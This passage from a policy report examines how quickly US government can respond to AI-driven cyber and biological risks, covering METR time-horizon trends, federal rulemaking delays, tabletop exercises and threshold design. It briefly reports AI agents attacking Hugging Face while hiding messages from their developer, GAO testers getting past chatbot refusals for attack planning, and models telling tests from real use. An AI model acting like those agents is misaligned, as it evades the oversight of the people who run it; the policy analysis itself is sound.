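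**Noticing an outbreak.** If screening fails, doctors, laboratories and tests of sewage may pick up the disease. Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every d days, finding the outbreak t days sooner means facing fewer cases by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of 4 days, a warning 12 days earlier leaves one-eighth as many infections to deal with.

**Countermeasures.** Health officials then need tests, drugs, masks and vaccines. In 2020 scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but 11 months passed before American regulators authorised one. A software vendor can sometimes finish a patch in an afternoon. Because vaccines take so much longer, the response to a biological attack depends much more on what the government has bought and tested in advance.

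### What the administration promised on biology

Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research in May 2025, two months before the Action Plan. It gave his science adviser 90 days to revise or replace a 2024 framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The deadline passed in August, and the year ended without a new framework. It was unclear whether the old requirement, which had been about to take effect, would apply.

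The Action Plan went further on paper, recommending that every institution with federal research money use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' word. It also proposed a way for suppliers to share data, so that a suspicious customer turned away by one company couldn't go to another. There is little public evidence that this data sharing has been set up. The plan's third biological proposal, government testing of AI models for biological risks, has made the most progress, through CAISI.

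Even if fully enforced, a rule tied to federal grants wouldn't cover someone spending private money. Closing that gap would probably take an act of Congress.

The offices that would manage an outbreak have also shrunk. Congress created a White House pandemic office in 2022, so a president can't abolish it alone, but the Trump administration left it almost without staff in 2025. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned that July. The health department announced in March 2025 that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which tracks outbreaks, would lose about 2,400 employees, though it later brought some of them back.

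In August 2025 the department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money should go to other kinds of vaccines. Because mRNA is among the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new virus, the decision probably lengthens the "act" step in an emergency.

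### How much can AI help a novice?

The case for spending more on these defences depends partly on whether AI makes biological attacks easier. The best direct evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. Unlike DualChem, it directly measures how much AI improves people's performance.

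The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. Their tasks, such as growing cells, stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about 4 of 77 people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about 5 of 76) in the internet group.

Nearly all the novices failed to finish the physical work, and the models didn't measurably help them. But with so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. On cell culture, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it,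 though that gap might be due to chance.

The participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have come out. RAND found that recent models have improved mostly on the harder biology tasks, so the trial's result may not hold for them. The trial also involved only novices. A trained biologist who has the hands-on lab skills but lacks one piece of knowledge could gain more from a model.

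### Do these defences work at any pace of AI?

Supporters of this approach argue that it works no matter who builds a dangerous model or how soon it arrives, so nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous. A patched controller resists attacks from a criminal, a Chinese agency or a runaway AI agent, and sewage testing finds a virus whether it came from a laboratory or an animal. Supporters also argue that the money isn't wasted if AI turns out to be less of a threat than expected.

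That view is mostly right about what to defend, but it overestimates how quickly defenses can be put in place. Operators have to install patches before attackers strike, and better AI models shorten the time available. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny, each with its own budget and backlog. The federal government can have a directive ready in eight days, but the last small utility may still take years to replace an old controller.

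A utility that patches its controllers protects its own customers even if the neighbouring town does nothing, so partial progress is worthwhile. Partial progress helps less with DNA screening, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. A binding national rule is therefore more valuable for DNA suppliers than for most other targets, and there are far fewer of them to regulate than there are water systems.

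Critics also object that stronger networks do little against an AI system that escapes human control. The attack on Hugging Face partly counters this objection, since the company detected OpenAI's agents and stopped them within days. But the same agents had been passing messages inside OpenAI for two months. Patching every hospital and utility in the country would not have revealed those messages, and a system that misuses access its developer has given it may not need a software flaw.

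## How quickly government has responded, compared with the pace of AI

CISA wrote its patching directive in eight days, but its rule on reporting cyberattacks is still unfinished more than four and a half years after Congress ordered it. Whether either speed is good enough depends partly on how much AI improves in the meantime.

### The time horizon and how fast it doubles

METR, one of the two groups that examined the attack on Hugging Face, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish. It pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

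chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so METR calls h the 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the time the agent spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents finish a task, they typically do so several times faster than people.

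In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The horizon doubled about every 196 days across models since 2019, every 131 days across those since 2023, and every 89 days across those since 2024. These estimates depend partly on METR's choice of tasks. When METR updated its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

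Newer estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and finds that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

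Measurements of the longest time horizons are the least reliable. METR warns on its tracker that its older task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models fail too few of the tasks. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for the new set are estimates. Even in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

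The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the LessWrong forum, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong too.

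A second reanalysis gives a reason to be careful with the 89-day figure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour. The best models thus passed through most of this easier range in about a year, which may explain part of the fast doubling since 2024.

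AI progress may also be speeding up inside the companies. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Their main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), is that Anthropic's scores on its capability index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

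Outsiders can't settle this disagreement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help competitors speed up. METR's public chart of time horizons also leaves out the unreleased models that produced the acceleration at Anthropic, so officials who follow it may be several months behind what the companies are using.

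### Counting a delay in doublings

If the horizon doubles every d days, then over a delay of D days it grows by a factor of:

2^(D/d)

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to write its report. In that time, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2 if it doubles every four months, or about 1.5 if it doubles every 196 days. Over an 18-month rulemaking, it grows by a factor of about 22 at the faster rate and 7 at the slower one. With a doubling time of 89 days, the factor would be about 71, but that figure extrapolates METR's steepest and least certain trend for a year and a half.

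The choice of doubling time therefore matters little for a measure that takes weeks, but a great deal for one that takes years. The whole response in the water utility case took 45 days, and the horizon grows only about 30 per cent in that time, even at the four-month rate. An official handling that emergency could mostly ignore the trend and focus on the criminals and the patches, while one drafting a regulation has to write it for models that nobody has built yet.

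### Why ten times the horizon is not ten times the danger

The horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, but danger also depends on other things. Some dangers have thresholds, so a slight improvement could turn a model that just fails to take over a water utility's pump controller into one that can shut off the water. Once a model can do this reliably, further doublings of the horizon add little to the danger for that utility. A person trying to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so the model's horizon could grow tenfold without making an attack ten times as likely.

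The danger a model poses can also grow faster than its time horizon. In the British institute's simulated network attack, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in twice as many attempts as the earlier one. A small improvement at each of the attack's 32 steps would be enough to cause that increase.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can usually check the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on real research tasks at the company rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, the agents therefore probably had a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that would take a person around two or three hours, well short of a working week.

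Naam, an author and investor, compared the two kinds of evidence at an 80 per cent success rate. For real tasks, he estimated a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, the growth factors above are too high for ordinary work.

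Models also did badly on other tests of judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR asked models to design AI evaluations it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough.

This is less comforting for cybersecurity than for most other fields. Faisal reports that the fast trend holds for work with a checkable answer, and a hacker or AI agent can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked. Poor judgement can also make an agent dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled hackers, but they pursued a goal that no sensible employee would have chosen.

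So the growth factors are best read as a warning about how quickly a plan goes out of date. Officials can't use them to estimate how much time is left before a disaster, because that depends on W.

### How long federal action has taken

The table lists some measured federal delays and the growth in the time horizon that the formula gives for each. The first three delays begin with the White House order of 2 June 2026.

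| Action | Days | Growth if doubling takes 196 days | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's patching directive | 8 | 1.03 times | 1.05 times |
| The Gold Eagle clearinghouse | 42 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| The framework for early access to models | 60 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| The Super Intelligence Force's report, if on time | 120 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| From Order 14110 to a proposed reporting rule | 315 | 3 times | 6 times |
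| The Take It Down Act, from introduction to signature | 335 | 3.3 times | 6.7 times |
| Order 14110, from signature to revocation | 448 | 4.9 times | 13 times |
| An 18-month rulemaking | 547 | 7 times | 22 times |

The fast actions needed no new power over anyone outside the government. CISA already had authority over civilian agencies, and companies take part in Gold Eagle and the framework voluntarily. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came even faster, because Commerce could use a 2018 law.

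A government measure can take effect months after it is issued. CISA issued its directive on 10 June but gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December, to meet the new patching times. T in the response chain therefore ends on 7 December, at least for the slowest agencies.

The Commerce Department was too slow to finish Biden's reporting rule before Trump revoked Order 14110, the authority behind it, on his first day in office. The department took 315 days to propose the rule, which left 133 days to collect comments, answer them and issue a final version. Because there was no final rule, Trump could end the reports that day. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, since an agency usually has to go through a public process to repeal one.

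Eighteen months is optimistic for a major regulation. In a 2009 study of 16 important federal rules, GAO found that agencies took about four years on average to finish one, and that the time ranged from about one year to nearly 14. Four years is a full presidential term, so a typical rule started on a president's first day may not be finished before the president leaves office.

The rule that would require infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks to CISA is a close parallel for AI regulation. Congress ordered the rule in March 2022, after a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline in 2021. The law gave CISA two years to publish a proposal and 18 more months to issue the final rule. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, roughly on schedule, but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. As of early December 2026, the rule is still under review, 32 months after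 the proposal. No court case held it up, and both parties voted for the law.

Agencies can issue rules faster if they have a strong legal basis and are willing to skip the usual public comment period, as Commerce did with its November rule on rented AI chips. Courts sometimes overturn rules made this way, so an agency needs a good reason for the hurry.

The Take It Down Act, one of the few federal laws to deal directly with AI, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senators introduced it in June 2024, Trump signed it in May 2025, and websites then had a year to set up a way to remove the images. The law addressed an obvious harm and had wide support and few powerful opponents, but it still took nearly two years from its introduction to take full effect. A law on frontier models would probably take longer because it would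 face more opposition.

### Four emergencies

The federal government's usual pace may be a poor guide to how quickly it would act in an emergency. Four responses from 2008 and 2020 show how quickly it can act and where delays occur.

| Emergency | Clock starts | Measure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | Rescue law, 3 October; first money to large banks, 28 October | 18; 43 |
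| COVID-19 testing | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, 10 January 2020 | Regulators let more laboratories use their own tests, 29 February | 50 |
| COVID-19 relief law | Trump declares a national emergency, 13 March 2020 | Law signed, 27 March; first payments, mid-April | 14; about 30 |
| Vaccine programme | Genetic sequence, 10 January 2020; programme announced, 15 May | First vaccine authorised, 11 December | 336; 210 |

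These response times make the government look faster than it was, because some of them start when the harm was already obvious. One of the first clear signs of the banking crisis came on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds. Counting from that date, the rescue law took 421 days.

The Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion one day after Lehman Brothers failed. A law from the 1930s already let it make emergency loans. The Treasury had no comparable power to support the whole banking system, so it had to ask Congress for $700 billion.

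In April 2008, Treasury officials wrote a memo, nicknamed "Break the Glass", that set out ways to buy banks' bad loans or put money into the banks directly. This preparation made the later bailout proposal quick to write, but the House voted the bill down on 29 September. Share prices fell sharply that afternoon, which changed enough votes for the House to pass a revised version four days later.

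**Testing for COVID-19.** The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had an authorised test by 4 February, 25 days after the virus's genetic sequence came out. Within days, public health laboratories found that one part of the kit gave unreliable results. Many hospital and university laboratories could have made their own tests, but the emergency declaration that let regulators authorise the CDC's kit quickly also required those laboratories to get authorisation for theirs. Regulators relaxed the requirement on 29 February.

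About three weeks passed between the first complaints and that decision. If infections doubled every four days, they grew about 38-fold over those weeks. An emergency power slowed the response because it made it depend almost entirely on one agency's product. Using a single classified NSA benchmark to choose covered frontier models carries a similar risk. That risk is smaller because CAISI can still test a model under its own agreements.

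Congress passed a COVID-19 relief package worth about $2.2 trillion two weeks after the national emergency declaration, with a Senate vote of 96 to 0. Businesses had closed in every state, so members could see the problem without expert help. How quickly aid arrived depended on the systems already in place. The IRS had bank details for millions of households and started paying them about two weeks after the law passed, but unemployment benefits went through the states' old computer systems, and many people waited weeks or months.

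Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years before the Covid-19 vaccine programme began, and a 2004 law let regulators authorise a vaccine in an emergency before full approval. The government also had the money to pay companies to make doses while trials were still testing whether the vaccines worked, though it would have had to throw away the doses of any vaccine that failed. Officials prepared less for delivery. They had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but states had given only about 2.8 million first doses by then.

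In all four cases, officials moved fastest where a law, a payment system or a body of research already existed. For example, export law was already in place when Commerce acted on Anthropic's models in June.

The comparison is limited because Congress responded in 2008 and March 2020 mainly by spending money, which it can do quickly once it agrees. In an AI emergency, officials might need engineers to trace an agent through thousands of logs, or thousands of utilities to patch their controllers in a week, and new funding can't provide that immediately. The harm might also be hard to see. The attack on Hugging Face became public on 16 July, but it didn't close businesses or crash markets, and nearly five months later Congress has not passed a law in response.

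### An audit that took most of a year

The newest federal audit is more about AI companies' safeguards than the government's response, but it indicates how fast a watchdog can work. GAO conducted it from December 2025 to October 2026 at the request of Democratic Senator Maggie Hassan, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They randomly assigned two platforms to help plan a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards interfered by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them every time and had usable information from each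 platform in less than 12 hours. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to produce plans that GAO judged largely viable.

Many of the details were already on the internet. GAO was mainly concerned about speed, because plans that might otherwise have taken weeks or months took hours. In the response chain, AI had shortened the part of W when an attacker is still preparing and police might notice. The plans still had to work in practice, and GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the four companies.

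GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* is dated 16 October but was released on 18 November, five to eight months after the tests. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows to roughly 2.4 to 4 times its length in that time. OpenAI told ABC News that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but GAO's tests can't show whether the claim is wrong. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans a hearing in January, so senators will discuss results from models that are most of a year old. A small set of tests repeated every few months would be more useful to them than one thorough audit.

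### Testing the government on paper

A 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues is the most direct study of federal readiness for an AI emergency. With no outside participants, they invented three emergencies and asked how the government could detect and respond to each.

One of the three scenarios is the theft of a model's weights. In it, an American company has paused work on a very powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with help from an employee, and uses the model to build stronger ones. Wasil and colleagues concluded that the government would have few options after the theft, so it has to do nearly all of its preparation beforehand.

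Under one proposal, if a company lost control of a system that speeds up AI research, the government would halt the system's development, secure its weights, and bring AI and security experts together within the first 48 hours. As of 2026, officials could arrange that meeting, but they still lack clear legal power to order the halt.

The paper ends with ten recommendations, including regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, government auditors inside the companies, an emergency unit, and regular drills. Wasil and colleagues also wanted plans that tie particular warning signs to particular responses. The Super Intelligence Force now does some of the work they proposed for an emergency unit. Private auditors have arrived before government ones. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones'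 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but the company decides whether the access continues.

The study's weakness is that the same people wrote both the emergency scenarios and the responses, so it could not reveal unexpected responses from officials. It also describes the government as it was in 2024. One of the detection methods it listed, Biden's reporting requirement, no longer exists, but agencies have since gained a framework for early access and experience with several real incidents.

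### Tabletop exercises

In June 2024, CISA led the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, talking through an invented emergency and what they would do at each stage. A second exercise, held that September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, the company that later built DualChem, covered an incident involving AI in the financial sector.

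The main result was the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, seven months after the first exercise and six days before Biden left office. It explains what a company should tell CISA about an AI incident and how CISA will share the information. Companies can choose whether to follow it, and it relies partly on the legal protections of the information-sharing act that expires on 11 December 2026.

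The exercises dealt mainly with people attacking AI systems. In July 2026, the AI agents carried out the attack, and their developer didn't know. A company can use a playbook for reporting incidents only after it discovers an incident.

RAND has run exercises on crises closer to a loss of control. In one scenario, published in 2025, participants played the president's senior security advisers after a wave of cyberattacks on infrastructure. They first had to work out whether a foreign state, criminals or AI agents acting on their own were responsible. This mattered because a threat of retaliation might deter a government but would not deter a runaway agent. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem in July 2026, when it couldn't tell who had attacked it.

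Exercises like these are good at showing when two agencies both think they are in charge, or when neither does, but they are poor at measuring T. Someone hands the players the first warning, so the exercise skips the "notice" step, which took OpenAI 69 days. A player can announce that the utilities will install a patch, and nobody has to wait 43 days for them to do it. The players also know that an emergency is coming and have cleared their calendars. A different group of 50 people might also have produced a different result.

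The government has also found weaknesses without fixing them in time. From January to August 2019, the health department ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new influenza virus spreading from China to the United States. Nineteen federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part. A draft report that October described confusion about which agency was in charge and shortages of money and equipment. COVID-19 reached the United States about three months later and exposed the same problems. Because the exercises simulated influenza, participants had little reason to consider what would happen if the CDC's test for an unfamiliar virus didn't work.

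A timed drill would give better evidence than a discussion. CISA could send a practice warning to several hundred water utilities without telling them the date in advance, and count how many had acted on it after three days. The count would probably be low, but it would replace one of the guesses in the response chain with a measurement.

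## Whether rules can be made before the risks are understood

Lawmakers often have to act before anybody can describe a danger well, whereas a drill tests how officials respond to one that somebody has already described. Scholars of technology have long doubted that lawmaking can work under these conditions, because lawmakers who act early have to guess, and waiting to learn more means the rules arrive after the damage.

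### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made the classic version of the argument in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To control a technology's harmful effects, a society has to know what they are and be able to change the technology.
2. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects yet.
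3. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.
4. A society therefore can't control the harm early, when it lacks knowledge, or late, when it lacks power.

"When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

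With AI, the late stage can come very quickly. Z.ai could change GLM-5.2 freely until it published the weights, and after that nobody could recall it.

The best reply is Parson's argument, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, that experience since the 1970s refutes the extreme form of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators can control a new engine's exhaust without understanding the engine. Engineers built several layers of protection into planes and reactors even though they couldn't calculate the exact risk of a crash or a reactor failure. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger and resumed under stricter laboratory rules.

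Parson also found that control is harder when the harm occurs in a way nobody knew about. For example, people thought chlorofluorocarbons were harmless until chemists worked out in the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. By this test, Collingridge's dilemma is weakest for cyberattacks, because AI models exploit the kinds of software flaws that defenders have studied for decades. Officials can also write rules for DNA orders without knowing how a model works. The dilemma is strongest for a system that deceives its own developer, because nobody has long experience with such systems.

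History is less reassuring about whether rules will come early enough. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they made manufacturers cut emissions. Acting late worked because the damage built up over decades and much of it was reversible.

### Slow law and law that is always too slow

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant set it out in a 2011 book chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*. He argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures are gridlocked, agencies struggle to update their rules and courts move slowly. He concludes that some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no real oversight.

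The federal record supports the claim that law is slow. CISA, for example, still hasn't finished the rule on reporting cyberattacks that Congress ordered in March 2022. But law would always be too slow only if every legal measure took longer than the time available to deal with each danger. In June 2026, Commerce was able to get two of Anthropic's models offline within hours because Congress had already passed the law it used, in 2018.

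Old laws can cover technologies that their drafters never imagined. Congress gave the FTC power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices in 1938, and the agency used that power against Rite Aid's facial recognition in 2023. But broad wording also gives officials more discretion, and companies can't be sure in advance what the law allows. Anthropic made much the same complaint about the June letter. The slowness of law is therefore a reason to write emergency powers early, with limits on how officials use them, rather than not at all.

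Marchant prefers soft law, meaning standards and codes of conduct that people can revise quickly but courts don't enforce. He concedes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that it may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". The White House accord is soft law that the companies agreed to quickly and can drop just as quickly.

### The evidence dilemma

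*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. A sceptic can conclude that well-founded rules will always come too late.

Better testing won't remove the dilemma soon. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves, that test scores predict real behaviour poorly, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

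But not every rule needs the same amount of proof. Roughly, a rule is worth having if:

p × L × r > c

Here p is the yearly chance of a serious incident, L is the damage it would do, r is the share of that damage the rule would prevent, and c is the rule's yearly cost. Suppose an incident would do $10 billion of damage, and a reporting rule that costs $20 million a year would prevent a fifth of it by giving early notice. The rule is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an incident is above 1 per cent. A compulsory delay for every new model that prevented the same share of damage but cost $2 billion a year could never be worth more than it cost. These numbers are invented, and deaths don't convert neatly into dollars, but the example shows how officials who are very unsure about p can still have good reason to adopt a cheap rule and reject an expensive one.

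Companies already make decisions before the risks are understood. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The trial published in February 2026 found no measurable help from models of that period, so the companies may have been too cautious, in which case they can loosen the safeguards.

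Governments can also take steps to get evidence sooner. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recommends that governments seek information about risks, and warns that demanding more proof can be a delaying tactic, as it was for the tobacco industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of broad agreement among AI researchers, supports reporting rules for frontier developers because the rules generate evidence. Such rules are useful even if the evidence shows that the risk is small, since officials would want to know that too.

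### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose that in 2023 a developer needed 10^26 operations to train a model with some dangerous ability, and that lawmakers chose that figure, the same one as in Biden's order, as their threshold. Developers then find more efficient training methods. If the computing needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, three years later it is:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

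The model is as dangerous as before, but the rule no longer covers it. The size of the gap depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed in 2026 | Share of the 2023 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 1/6 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1/27 |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10^23 | about 1/149 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1/216 |

The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, which found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Epoch's 95 per cent interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction a year. A sixfold rate is slightly above that range but still plausible, because the estimate measured how well models predict text and used data from before today's reasoning models. Nobody has a good estimate for dangerous abilities, and the computing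 needed for a given level of hacking skill may fall faster or more slowly than it does for text prediction.

At any of these rates, lawmakers would need to lower the threshold over time to keep covering the same ability, and the FRONTIER Act would not let Commerce lower it.

A training threshold also leaves out the computing a model uses after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gives better answers when it has more time to work on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. Lawyers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls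 this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which a legal rule relies on a stand-in that doesn't work.

Computing does have one big advantage as a trigger for regulation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can see who is preparing one before the model exists.

A threshold based on tested ability, like the NSA's classified benchmark, wouldn't go out of date in the same way. A model that can take over a water utility's controllers would cross it however little computing power its developer used. But testers need a finished or nearly finished model, and they may fail to bring out its full ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that this kind of threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would subject them to the rules. The two kinds of threshold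 probably work best together. A low computing threshold would determine who must run tests, and the results would determine which safeguards they need, though a very efficient developer could still stay below the computing threshold.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky explains if-then commitments, an idea he helped develop, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and the developer will delay the model if those protections aren't ready.

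His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model whose advice could give someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

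Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks, such as answering biology questions or doing laboratory work with a harmless substitute. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from being dangerous. Developers can also leave a margin by adding the protections when a model gets close to that point.

People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on such a commitment. If the ability never appears, the developer will have spent little beyond the cost of the tests. A government could make the same kind of commitment by deciding in advance what it will do once testers have reproduced an attack.

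The main weakness of a voluntary promise is that whoever makes it can change it. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company framework of this kind. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the revision abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Anthropic reasoned that, given the competition, blindly following that principle would not make the world safer. Karnofsky, by then at the company, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and noted that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

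The condition itself can also be disputed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the LessWrong forum, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deception. The post argues that models have now done this or nearly done it, and nobody has paused. No company made that commitment in 2020, so none has broken it, but the example shows how people can get used to a warning sign.

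Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to be enough. In 2024 he thought policymakers might be able to turn the ones that had been tested into regulation in about two years, and that time has passed. State laws now require companies to publish safety frameworks. But ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law requires the safety practices in them to be adequate.

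### Rules that expire or update

Lawmakers can set an end date for a rule they expect to become outdated. Congress then has to review it, and a bad rule expires unless somebody defends it. Good rules can expire too, as the 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks has done twice.

Congress could instead tell an agency to update the details, as the AI Kill Switch Act would by requiring yearly updates to its definitions. The agency would need staff who understand the technology, and often many months for public comment. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to state plainly what the agency may change.

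A third option is an industry body that writes binding rules under government supervision. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. Lawfare reports that the executive branch has been considering such a body for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and they could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The industry would supply the expertise, but it might write rules that suit the largest companies. A strong supervising agency would reduce that risk, but it would need much of the expertise that the government now lacks.

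### Regulating the company instead of the model

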